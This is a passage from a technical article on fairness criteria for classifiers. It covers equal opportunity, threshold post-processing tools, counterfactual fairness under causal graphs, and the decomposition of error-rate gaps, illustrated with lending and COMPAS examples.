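Cruz and Hardt think earlier studies reached different conclusions because they made unequal comparisons. Many compared a post-processed model with exactly equal rates with competitors whose rates were only nearly equal, or started from base models that differed in accuracy. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt first removed the fairness constraint from each competing model by choosing the thresholds that made it most accurate, which they call unprocessing. They tested equalised odds on tabular data, but did not test images or text, where a model's scores may be further from the true probabilities.

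### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues compared the cost of each criterion in the credit simulation, which used 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The study covered Asian, black, Hispanic and white people.

Their simulated lender made money on anyone with a chance of at least 82% of not defaulting, so a default cost it about 4.6 times what a good customer earned. They chose 82% because it corresponded to a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates. The lender then maximised its profit under different rules:

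| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | The most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal acceptance rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal acceptance rates overall | 69.8% |

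Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity.

The race-blind rule gave up almost no profit, but it did little to improve fairness. Black people who would not default were still much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. For each group, the equal-opportunity threshold lay between the most profitable threshold and the demographic-parity threshold.

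These percentages come from one 2003 dataset and assume one break-even point. Hardt and colleagues also used default on any account because it showed the difference between their two criteria more clearly. For an individual new loan, the default rate at a score of 620 was only about 2%. Under equal opportunity, a lender can keep much less than 92.8% of its maximum profit. In the normal example, a lender that loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would keep 77%.

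### Current tools

The open-source Python package Fairlearn includes ThresholdOptimizer, a version of the 2016 method. The user supplies a model, a constraint such as equal true-positive rates, and a goal such as accuracy. The tool tries a grid of target rates between 0 and 1 (1,000 values by default), works out each group's thresholds for each target, and keeps the thresholds that do best on the chosen goal. Since version 0.13.0, the user can also set a tolerance for any constraint except equalised odds.

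Even for equal opportunity, the tool usually chooses at random between two neighbouring thresholds, because a finite sample has gaps between its scores and a single threshold rarely hits the target exactly. In an example from the Fairlearn user guide, a model uses hospital records to predict which diabetes patients will be readmitted. The tool predicts readmission for every woman with a score above 0.110 and, at random, for 37% of those between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, the two thresholds are 0.104 and 0.099, and the random choice almost never matters.

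Because of the lottery, Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, got different predictions each time he ran the tool on the same data, until he also fixed the random seed for the prediction step. A bank that doesn't fix this seed could refuse an application in the morning and accept the same one in the afternoon.

Narla also used eight evaluations in areas such as lending, health care and criminal justice to study when the tool helps. He tested demographic parity and equalised odds, so the results bear on equal opportunity only indirectly. Where acceptance rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where they had differed by less than 5 points, it widened the gap in 3 of 4. All five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds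 on data that the model had not trained on. A lender should therefore take one of these steps, and may want to leave a small gap alone.

Cruz and Hardt released a package, error-parity, which can find thresholds for an approximate version of either criterion. Its documentation, socialfoundations' *Constraints*, lists equal opportunity with a tolerance among the options. According to socialfoundations' *Core concepts*, users can also set separate costs for false positives and false negatives, which suits a lender for whom a default is worse than a lost customer.

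Several methods from 2025 and 2026 let a lender change the balance between accuracy and fairness without retraining. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) find every pair of true-positive and false-positive rates that the score can produce for each group before choosing any thresholds. They then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose the pairs that give the highest accuracy within the fairness tolerances. The lender mixes thresholds to reach those rates while changing as few decisions as possible. The method can handle several criteria at once, such as equalised odds and demographic parity, if the lender accepts approximate versions of them.

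Sharma and colleagues estimate how much accuracy any method would have to give up, using only each person's group and probability of being qualified. For each value of λ, they calculate the thresholds, the error rate and the gap, and they search for the λ that meets a given tolerance. This produces a curve of the lowest possible error rate for each gap. A lender whose model lies well above the curve could make it fairer without making it less accurate.

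The features that a model learns can also reduce the accuracy lost in later adjustments. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, train a model so that the people whose decisions depend on the tolerance have probabilities close to the strictest fair threshold. Relaxing the tolerance slightly then restores the more accurate decision for many of them. In tests with demographic parity on two image datasets and two tabular ones, the method offered better trade-offs overall than ordinary separate thresholds. The improvement was smallest on Adult, an older census dataset much like one that Cruz and Hardt used, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The thresholds for equal opportunity have the form derived above, but Sakata and Fukuchi did not report experiments with them.

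Thresholds can also become outdated when base rates change, for example when a recession raises the default rate more in one group than in another. The method in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) estimates the new base rates from applicants whose outcomes are still unknown, corrects the probabilities and resets the thresholds. If repayers' scores keep the same distribution, the old score thresholds still give equal true-positive rates but may no longer be the most profitable. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends post-processing to decisions with more than two outcomes.

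All the threshold rules above require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides, and to treat two people with the same score differently because of their groups. Fairlearn's guide warns that this could count as disparate treatment under American anti-discrimination law, or direct discrimination under European law.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, do not ask for the applicant's group at that stage. They start from the most accurate decision for each applicant and calculate a "bias score", which compares the reduction in the gap from reversing that decision with the resulting loss of accuracy. For equal opportunity, the lender reverses the decisions whose bias scores pass a single threshold. Most of these decisions concern applicants about whom the model was least sure.

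The lender still has to use the other features to estimate how likely each applicant is to belong to each group. Features that act as proxies for group membership can lead a lender to discriminate, but here they help it equalise the rates. If the features reveal little about group membership, the lender has to reverse more decisions to close the same gap, and loses more accuracy than it would with separate thresholds.

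## How equal opportunity follows from counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision on a person would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group. Whether a decision meets this requirement depends on the reason for the gap between the groups, whereas separate thresholds can equalise true-positive rates whatever the reason. Under some causal graphs, any score that meets the requirement also gives both groups the same true-positive rate, which gives equal opportunity a causal justification.

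### The definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision rule counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with features X = x and group A = a, and for the other group a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(a′) is the decision the applicant would have received as a member of group a′. Both sides of the equation describe the same applicant, rather than two people from different groups who have the same features.

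Working out the right-hand side takes three steps. Suppose an applicant's score X equals their financial reliability, U, minus five points if they belong to group 1:

X = U − 5A

Suppose an applicant from group 1 scores 57. The lender infers that U is 62, sets the group to 0, holds U fixed, and recalculates the score as 62. A common threshold of 60 is unfair because the lender refuses this applicant but would have accepted them as a member of group 0. Thresholds of 60 for group 0 and 55 for group 1 would be fair, as would a common threshold of 60 on X + 5A, which adds back the 5 points that group 1 loses.

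In this example, ignoring group membership makes a lender treat people unfairly, and using it removes the unfairness. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do people of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour will overcharge people of that race. If it also knows the driver's race, it can work out how much it can infer about aggression from the colour. Kusner and colleagues note that, in a simple linear version of this case, the predictions of an insurer that uses both also satisfy equal opportunity.

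### Why it is hard to apply

Nobody can observe the same applicant as a member of both groups. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) explain in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that data about other people do not always help. Two causal models can share a graph and fit the same observations but imply different counterfactual outcomes for the same person. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments generally cannot falsify equations like the one above, because infinitely many others fit the same results. They recommend treating such models as provisional conjectures.

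People can also disagree about the graph, which determines what the lender may use. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of American law students from a survey of 21,790 people. They believed that race and sex affected both the students' earlier grades and their admission-test scores, so a fair model could not use any recorded feature directly. One of their models inferred a hidden trait, "knowledge", from the grades and scores, and had a typical error of 0.929. Another used the part of each grade and score that race and sex did not explain, and had a typical error of 0.918. A model that used everything, including race and sex, had a typical error of 0.873. Someone who drew the graph differently could have kept more of the features and lost less accuracy.

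It is also unclear what it means for "the same person" to belong to another group. Anthis and Veitch imagine a court assessing the risk that Bob, a Black defendant, will reoffend. A White Bob might have White parents, or White grandparents too, or the change might go back further. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or somewhere else. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that the definition means nothing until one chooses which of these alternative worlds to consider and how to judge which is closest to the real one.

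Researchers sometimes avoid this question by changing only how a decision-maker perceives an applicant, for example by putting a different name on a job application. That experiment is feasible, but it leaves out any earlier effects of race on the applicant's schooling or income, which are much of what counterfactual fairness is supposed to cover.

### What it can cost

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues raise a different objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They consider a college with a limited number of places that wants both graduates and diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision-maker would prefer some other policy within the same limit on places. The paper proves that policies satisfying any of several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness, are almost always strongly Pareto dominated. In a simulation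 of 100,000 applicants, each causally fair policy they tested had an alternative with more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

The theorem assumes that the decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group, and may disagree only about how much diversity matters. Each group must contain some applicants worth admitting, and the value of applicants must vary smoothly, with no large cluster at a single level. "Almost always" means any exception depends on an exact coincidence in the data. For definitions that limit the effects of group membership, the theorem also assumes that the characteristics used to compare applicants take a finite number of values.

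Under a second, more restrictive theorem, a counterfactually fair policy must admit everyone with the same probability if the college sees only race and a test score that race affects. Take the applicant with the best chance of admission, say 90%. Had this applicant belonged to the other group, they might have had any score, so their chance of admission would be the average over that whole group. Counterfactual fairness requires this average to be 90% as well. Since nobody has a chance above 90%, everyone in the other group must have a chance of exactly 90%. By the same comparison, everyone else in the applicant's own group must also have a 90% chance.

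The argument works only if there are finitely many possible profiles and every applicant would have some chance of getting any given score if they belonged to the other group. If the college also recorded something that race does not affect, such as age, the policy could depend on age but on nothing else. The theorem fails if race shifts every applicant's score by the same amount, because thresholds that differ by that amount are then counterfactually fair, as in the five-point example. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, but the law-school model that used unexplained parts of grades assumes them. People disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is usable largely because they disagree about whether the effects are uniform, which no experiment can check.

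Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, distinguishes predictions from decisions in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva regards counterfactual fairness as a constraint on predictions, so a college can still pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background, when it turns predictions into offers. This reply partly answers the first theorem but is weaker against the second, because a college whose only information is a race-affected score would have nothing left to predict with.

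Nilforoshan and colleagues have a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, but their argument does not apply to equal opportunity. With a fixed number of places, requiring equal admission rates among future graduates determines both groups' thresholds. Those thresholds would equalise the rates among non-graduates only by coincidence. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among future graduates, so a pair of thresholds can satisfy it without being dominated.

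### Four steps

Let W stand for everything the lender can know about an applicant that group membership does not affect. W includes quantities that the lender has to calculate, such as X + 5A above. Starting from a counterfactually fair score R, the derivation goes through four statements:

1. R depends only on W.
2. R ⊥ A | Y
3. R ⊥ A | Y = 1
4. P(R > t | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(R > t | Y = 1, A = 1) for the lender's threshold t

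The last statement is equal opportunity. Each statement follows from the one above it, but deriving R ⊥ A | Y also requires the right kind of graph.

Restricting the score to W excludes no counterfactually fair score. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proved in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that a prediction stays the same under changes to an attribute exactly when it depends only on the part of the data that the attribute does not affect. They were mainly interested in text classifiers, but when the attribute is a protected one, this invariance is counterfactual fairness. The equivalence would fail if W contained only the columns in the lender's file, because the score X + 5A is fair even though it uses the applicant's group and a feature that the group affects.

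To get from W to R ⊥ A | Y, the outcome has to block every path between W and A. Suppose that W influences repayment, and that both repayment and group influence whether a person appears in the bank's records:

W → Y → record ← A

The record is a collider, and the data include only people who have one. This conditions on the record and opens the path between the group and W. Conditioning on Y closes the path again, because Y is the middle of a chain on it. Among people with the same outcome Y, W is therefore independent of the group, and so is any score calculated from W.

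This step replaces a claim about individuals with one about distributions, which can be checked but can hold even when the individual claim fails. For example, a bank could have two branches, one of which adds 20 points to every score. In group 0, people born on odd dates go to the generous branch and people born on even dates go to the other. In group 1, the assignment is reversed. About half of the repayers and half of the defaulters in each group get the bonus, so the score satisfies R ⊥ A | Y. Yet every applicant would have gone to the other branch had they belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues similarly object to criteria based on average effects, because half of the people could suffer strong discrimination while the other half benefit from it.

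Restricting the condition to repayers removes the protection for defaulters. In the earlier bell-curve example, repayers in group 1 score five points lower on average than those in group 0, while defaulters score the same in both groups. If the lender adds five points to everyone in group 1, R ⊥ A | Y = 1 holds, but defaulters in group 1 now score five points higher on average than those in group 0.

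Having equal true-positive rates at one threshold is a weaker condition than having them at every threshold. The earlier score, whose true-positive rates are equal at a threshold of 550 but not at 650, satisfies the last statement for t = 550 but does not satisfy R ⊥ A | Y = 1.

### Which graphs lead to equalised odds

Anthis and Veitch turned the step that depends on the graph into a general theorem, which also covers the opposite direction. It assumes faithfulness, so that independence in the data always reflects a blocked path and never a cancellation. It states that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to:

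- demographic parity, if and only if no open path connects W and A
- equalised odds, if and only if every path between W and A is either open and contains Y, or blocked by a variable other than Y
- calibration, if and only if every path between Y and A is either open and contains W, or blocked by a variable other than W

Calibration means that among people who get the same decision, the same share of each group is qualified. The conditions for equalised odds and calibration also hold if there are no such paths.

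A corollary shows that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equal opportunity, there called false-negative balance, if and only if the condition for equalised odds holds within the qualified part of the population.

Anthis and Veitch illustrate the theorem with three ways in which records can make group and outcome look related. Under measurement error, group membership affects what gets written down but not what people do. The police might, for example, report more of the crimes that one group commits:

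W → true outcome → recorded outcome ← A

Under selection on the label, the outcome and the group both affect who is in the data. Anthis and Veitch's example is a set of laboratory results, where sick people and richer people are both more likely to have had the test. This is the graph from the four steps:

W → Y → record ← A

Under selection on predictors, the features and the group determine who is in the data, as when people choose a bank partly because of their finances:

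Y ← W → record ← A

An invented example shows how the three differ. Two groups have 100 borrowers each. In each group, 50 people have a high score, of whom 40 repay, and 50 have a low score, of whom 20 repay. The score depends only on W, and the lender accepts the high scorers. The records on group 0 are complete, but those on group 1 are flawed in one of three ways.

| Records | Accepted | TPR | FPR | Repaid, of those accepted |
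|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, complete | 50% | 67% | 25% | 80% |
| Group 1, half of the defaulters recorded as having repaid | 50% | 56% | 25% | 90% |
| Group 1, half of the repayers missing | 43% | 67% | 25% | 67% |
| Group 1, half of the low scorers missing | 67% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The score is counterfactually fair in every row, but only the row with missing repayers matches group 0 on both the true-positive and the false-positive rate. The missing repayers are a random half of all repayers, so those who remain have the same distribution of scores as before. With half the repayers missing, the group's base rate changes, and so does its overall acceptance rate, so demographic parity fails.

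Measurement error leaves the acceptance rates equal. But the recorded outcome is a collider, so conditioning on it opens a path that was blocked. Group 1's recorded repayers now include 20 people who defaulted, most of whom have low scores. If the bank had instead recorded half of group 1's repayers as defaulters, the true-positive rates would have stayed equal and the false-positive rates would have differed.

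When low scorers are missing from the records, the path between W and A does not go through Y, so conditioning on Y cannot block it. Only calibration still holds, and a regulator who tested equal opportunity on these records would find a gap of 13 percentage points, even though the score treats everyone the same.

Veitch and colleagues show that equalised odds also follows under a graph outside these three, in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. This holds even if a common cause connects the outcome with the group. The path from W to A then starts with W ← Y and continues through the common cause, so conditioning on Y blocks it.

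Anthis and Veitch tested the three cases on the Adult income dataset, where the task is to predict who has a high income. They randomly assigned people to two artificial groups and changed the recorded race of most people in one of them, so that the group affected a feature. They then introduced each bias in turn and built a counterfactually fair predictor by averaging an ordinary model's predictions for a person in either group.

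| Bias | Equalised-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the label | −0.0021 | 0.1321 | 0.2225 |
| Measurement error | 0.0906 | −0.0005 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.0789 | 0.1428 | 0.0040 |

The gap is close to zero only where the theorem predicts it. Anthis and Veitch added the biases themselves, so this confirms the reasoning but is not evidence that real records fit any of the graphs. They also tested only one direction, starting with a fair predictor and measuring the gaps. They did not start with equal rates and check for counterfactual fairness.

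In the same experiment, under selection on the label, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on data without the bias (86.6% against 85.7%). Anthis and Veitch prove that no predictor can be more accurate than the fair one on the unbiased data in this case, provided the overall share of positive outcomes stays the same. Part of a fair predictor's apparent loss of accuracy can therefore come from testing it on biased data.

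### When group membership affects repayment

All of this assumes that group membership has no effect on the outcome itself. Anthis and Veitch call such an association between group and outcome "purely spurious", and they acknowledge that the assumption is an important limitation. Employers who discriminate against group 1 would violate it, because people who lose their jobs find it harder to repay. The graph then contains

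W → Y ← A

and Y is a collider. W and A are independent in the population, but comparing people with the same outcome makes them dependent.

Suppose the records for the same two groups of 100 are complete and correct, but discrimination lowers the chance of repayment in group 1 from 80% to 60% for high scorers and from 40% to 20% for low scorers. The lender still accepts everyone with a high score, so its rule is still counterfactually fair. It accepts 40 of the 60 repayers in group 0 (67%) and 30 of the 40 in group 1 (75%). Repaying is harder in group 1, so those who repay are more likely to have had high scores.

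Equal opportunity would require the lender to remove this difference, either by accepting more people from group 0 or by refusing some high scorers from group 1. Both changes would favour group 0, which suffered no discrimination. The derivation no longer guarantees equal true-positive rates, and which group has the higher rate depends on the numbers. The rates would have been equal if discrimination had halved everyone's chance of repaying, and group 1's would have been lower if it had cut high scorers' chances by more than half.

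The conflict is clearest for a perfect predictor. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage of equal opportunity that a lender who accepts exactly the people who will repay always satisfies it. Kusner and colleagues use the same lender as an example of unfairness. If an applicant will default because a prejudiced employer turned them down, they would have repaid as a member of the other group, and the lender would have accepted them. Kusner and colleagues propose predicting only as much of the outcome as W allows.

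The applicant may not gain from this. Silva considers a business owner whose customers may stay away out of prejudice. A counterfactually fair prediction leaves that prejudice out, but the owner still faces it and may end up in debt. Silva responds that lenders and governments should share more of the burden of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks. That seems right, but the case for counterfactual fairness then depends on policies that a lender does not control.

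### Equal rates that come from tuning

Even where the graph is right, a lender that has equalised its true-positive rates must also assume faithfulness to conclude that its decisions are counterfactually fair. The theorem states an equivalence, but the proof in Anthis and Veitch's appendix spells out only the other direction, from counterfactual fairness to equal rates.

Separate thresholds are a clear case in which faithfulness fails. In the bell-curve example, group membership affects the decision along two paths:

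A → R → Ŷ and A → Ŷ

The first path runs through the score, which is lower for repayers in group 1. The second runs through the threshold, which the lender set at 55 instead of 60 for that group so that the two effects would cancel. Faithfulness rules out such cancellation, so equal true-positive rates obtained by tuning do not show that a classifier is counterfactually fair. This is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, not a result that Anthis and Veitch state.

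Suppose, in the same example, that belonging to group 1 takes five points off every repayer's score but leaves defaulters' scores unchanged. With thresholds of 60 for group 0 and 55 for group 1, each repayer would get the same decision in either group. But a defaulter in group 1 who scores 57 gets a loan that they would have been refused in group 0. About 9% of group 1's defaulters get a loan only because of their group.

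Some repayers may also receive a different decision than they would have in the other group. The data show that repayers average five points lower in group 1, but not whether each loses five points or some lose 20 and others gain 10. The number of repayers affected depends on the correlation between a repayer's score in one group and the score the same person would have had in the other. With a correlation of 1, the tuned thresholds give every repayer the same decision in either group. With a correlation of 0.9, about 14% of repayers would have received a different decision in the other group, and with a correlation of 0.5, a third would have. The true-positive rates are 50% in all of these cases. Nobody can estimate the correlation, because each repayer belongs to only one group.

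Silva used a version of this counterexample against another claimed equivalence. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that a counterfactually fair algorithm always satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva rejects both as general statements. Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity only under some causal graphs, as the case of selection on the label confirms. Against the second claim, Silva standardises a feature within each group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The result has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But whether an individual would have had the same result in the other group again depends on a correlation that nobody can observe.

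Silva concludes that such an equivalence always rests on causal assumptions, and that one should identify any that are unstated. Demographic parity does imply counterfactual fairness under strong enough assumptions, such as a uniform shift in scores, but the implication depends mostly on those assumptions. Silva also describes subtracting the effect of group membership as "akin to creating an unfaithful distribution". This supports the inference about tuned thresholds, although Silva's example concerns demographic parity.

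Anthis and Veitch suggest using their theorem both to detect counterfactual unfairness and to enforce counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group fairness. The problem with tuning affects the second use much more than the first. If the graph is right, a gap in true-positive rates shows that a score is not counterfactually fair, even without assuming faithfulness. Equal rates are some evidence of counterfactual fairness if nobody adjusted the score to produce them, but if a lender did, they mostly reflect the adjustment.

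Enforcing the independence condition can work. Veitch and colleagues trained text classifiers with a penalty for violating the condition that matched the causal graph, and found that this worked well to make the predictions insensitive to the irrelevant attribute. Their classifiers took only the text as input, so unlike a rule with group-specific thresholds, they had no separate input with which to offset the attribute's effect.

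### A proposed bound on the gap

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a shortcut that needs no causal graph. Their method takes a finished model f(x, a), which predicts from features x and group a, and averages its predictions for the two groups:

f̂(x) = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

This resembles the averaging in Anthis and Veitch's experiment, but without the assumptions that make the result there counterfactually fair. The method is "counterfactual" only in that it changes the applicant's recorded group and keeps everything else about the applicant the same, ignoring any effect the group had on x.

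Arévalo and Oliva state that the averaged model's equalised-odds gap can never exceed

½ max E[ |f(x, a) − f(x, 1 − a)| | Y = y ]

where the maximum is over the two outcomes y. The expression measures how much the original model's predictions change when one flips the group. A lender could calculate it easily, and they suggest using it to certify that a model is fair enough for a regulator.

The bound is false. Suppose x is a postal code, coded 0 or 1, in a city so segregated that x always equals the applicant's group, and the model predicts f(x, a) = x. Flipping the recorded group doesn't change the prediction, so the bound is zero. But the averaged model is also x, which accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. If both groups contain repayers, the gap in true-positive rates is 100 percentage points.

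The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Arévalo and Oliva first write the gap correctly, as a comparison between people from different groups, whose features may differ. They then replace it with the comparison used in the bound, between two predictions for the same person with the same features, but the second comparison does not follow from the first. If features did have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, the averaged model would have no gap and the bound would be unnecessary.

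The method can still be useful. Arévalo and Oliva tested it with three types of model on each of three datasets. Averaging reduced the combined gap in true-positive and false-positive rates in all nine cases, usually with little loss of accuracy. The size of the reduction varied a lot. On the Adult data, the gap fell from 9.6 percentage points to less than one for a logistic regression, but only from 8.5 to 7.9 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A lender that uses the method should measure the remaining gap directly, because a model that discriminates through postal codes could score perfectly on the proposed certificate.

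## Equal rates with different causes

Equal true-positive rates do not show whether group membership caused any of a lender's decisions. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this with the two scenarios that Kilbertus and colleagues later reused in their proof.

### Two scenarios with identical statistics

In both scenarios, A is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and Y is +1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default. This coding keeps the formulas short. Each group makes up half of the population.

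In Scenario I, 88% of group +1 would repay, but only 12% of group −1:

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay))

The lender has two features. X₁ reveals the group, as the language someone speaks at home might, so X₁ = A. X₂ measures financial activity. It equals the outcome plus noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so it is related to the group only through repayment:

X₂ = Y + N(0, 1)

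The score R̃ = X₂ seems fair, and it satisfies equalised odds. But the lender can predict better by also using the group. The odds of repayment are e^(2a) for someone in group a, and learning that X₂ = x multiplies them by e^(2x). The best score therefore adds the two:

R* = A + X₂

A lender that uses R* is profiling. Of two applicants with the same financial activity, the one from group +1 scores two points higher.

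In Scenario II the lender has one feature, X₃, such as wealth. People with the same wealth are equally likely to repay, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x))

Wealth itself differs between the groups. In each group it follows a mixture of two bell curves:

Group +1: N(2, 1) for 88% of people and N(0, 1) for 12%

Group −1: N(0, 1) for 12% of people and N(−2, 1) for 88%

The best score is now wealth alone, R* = X₃. It violates equalised odds, although it does not look discriminatory. The best score that satisfies equalised odds is R̃ = X₃ − A, which uses group membership, A.

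The two scenarios produce the same data. In Scenario I, R* is the sum of the group, the outcome and the noise, so in group +1 it centres on 2 for the 88% who would repay and on 0 for the 12% who would default. This is the wealth distribution of Scenario II, and the distributions also match in group −1. The chance of repayment at any given R* follows the same formula in both scenarios, and R̃ always equals R* − A. The group, the outcome, R* and R̃ therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios.

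Any test that uses only these variables must give the same result in both scenarios. This is true of calibration tests as well as error-rate tests. People with the same R* are equally likely to repay in either group, so R* passes a calibration test even in Scenario I, where it uses the group directly. An auditor who also had all three features, but did not know what they meant, would learn only that X₃ = X₁ + X₂, which is true in both scenarios.

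### What separate thresholds do in each scenario

Suppose the lender counts every mistake equally. It can apply one threshold to R* or set a threshold for each group. Because R* = R̃ + A, the condition R̃ > t is the same as R* > t + A, so the threshold is t + 1 for group +1 and t − 1 for group −1. With t = 0, the results in both scenarios are:

| Thresholds on R* | TPR, group +1 | TPR, group −1 | FPR, group +1 | FPR, group −1 | Mistakes |
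|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 98% | 50% | 50% | 2% | 8% |
| +1 for group +1, −1 for group −1 | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

In Scenario I, the separate thresholds undo the profiling. The condition A + X₂ > t + A simplifies to X₂ > t, so the lender decides on financial activity alone.

Scenario II involves a correction by group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". Two applicants with a wealth of 0 each have a 50% chance of repaying, but only the one from group −1 gets a loan. The lender accepts people from group −1 whose chance is just above 12% and refuses people from group +1 whose chance is just below 88%. Hardt and colleagues defend the correction by arguing that an uncertain score can be more strongly related to the group than repayment is. Here, the correlation with the group is 0.83 for R* and 0.76 for repayment.

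The scenarios can also differ on counterfactual fairness. Hardt and colleagues leave the direction of some arrows open, so suppose the graphs are:

Scenario I: A ← common cause → Y → X₂

Scenario II: A → X₃ → Y

In Scenario I, changing a person's group would not change their financial activity, so R̃ is counterfactually fair. In Scenario II, changing a person's group would change their wealth. R̃ averages 0.76 in group +1 and −0.76 in group −1, and only the effect of the group can explain that difference. Some people would therefore have a different R̃ if they were in the other group, so R̃ is not counterfactually fair. But R̃ satisfies equalised odds in both scenarios, and therefore equal opportunity at every threshold.

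### Splitting a gap into three parts

An auditor who has a causal graph can divide a gap in error rates according to the causal paths that produce it, as Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) do in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*. Their motive is partly legal. In the United States, a plaintiff must show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity, so a gap in error rates alone does not establish liability.

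Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as high-risk. Here the qualified people are those who would not reoffend, and the favourable decision is a low-risk rating. Equal opportunity therefore requires the same rate of wrongful high-risk ratings in each group.

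Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a population in which a defendant's prior convictions are entirely determined by race. A demographic trait also always coincides with race, although race does not cause it. Code all three as 0 or 1, and consider three classifiers that each read one of them:

| The classifier reads | Path from group to decision | Gap in wrongful ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A → Ŷ | 1 |
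| Prior convictions | A → convictions → Ŷ | 1 |
| The demographic trait | A ← common cause → trait → Ŷ | 1 |

Each classifier rates everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0 as high-risk, so the gap between the groups is as large as it can be. All three classifiers have the same error rates, but the gap is direct for the one that uses race, indirect for the one that uses convictions, and spurious for the one that uses the trait.

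Real classifiers can combine all three kinds of path. To separate them, Zhang and Bareinboim use thought experiments about people with the same outcome, such as defendants who would not reoffend:

- For the direct part, take the people in group 0 and change only the group that the classifier reads. Keep their other features as they are, and see how much the rate of high-risk ratings changes.
- For the indirect part, leave the group that the classifier reads unchanged. Give the features that group membership affects, such as convictions, the values they would have had in the other group.
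- For the spurious part, imagine that everyone belongs to the same group, and compare the people who are really in group 1 with those who are really in group 0. Any difference that remains comes from traits that group membership does not affect.

If the gap is group 1's rate minus group 0's, then

gap = D(0→1) − I(1→0) − S(1→0)

where D, I and S are the direct, indirect and spurious parts, and the arrows give the direction of each comparison.

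The formula goes from group 0's rate to group 1's in three steps. The first step takes the people in group 0 and switches the group that the classifier reads, which adds D. The second changes their other features to the values they would have had in group 1. The third replaces these people with the real members of group 1. The last two terms have minus signs because Zhang and Bareinboim measure those steps from group 1 to group 0. The formula is exact for any classifier, even if the effects aren't linear.

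### When the parts cancel

The gap can be zero even when its parts are not. Suppose a savings club admits only members of group 1, so a savings record is more common in that group. The lender favours applicants with a record but also discriminates directly against group 1. For simplicity, assume that having a record is unrelated to whether an applicant repays, and that the groups' repayers differ in no other relevant way.

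| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of repayers with a savings record | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Accepted, of repayers without one | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Accepted, of all repayers | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

Equal opportunity holds exactly. But if the lender treated group 0's repayers as members of group 1 and their savings records stayed the same, it would accept only 50% of them, so the direct path contributes −10 percentage points. The savings club raises the rate from 50% back to 60%, so the indirect path contributes +10. The faithfulness assumption rules out this kind of cancellation.

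A spurious path can also hide a direct effect. In an invented example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a school system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes, whose pupils started the year at a low level, and the same share of teachers with strong classes. Weak classes are mostly in poor neighbourhoods, where the system rarely fires anyone. In rich neighbourhoods, it fires a quarter of the teachers with weak classes. If every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with 4.4% if every teacher had a strong one. This example concerns overall rates, but the same thing can happen among people with the same outcome.

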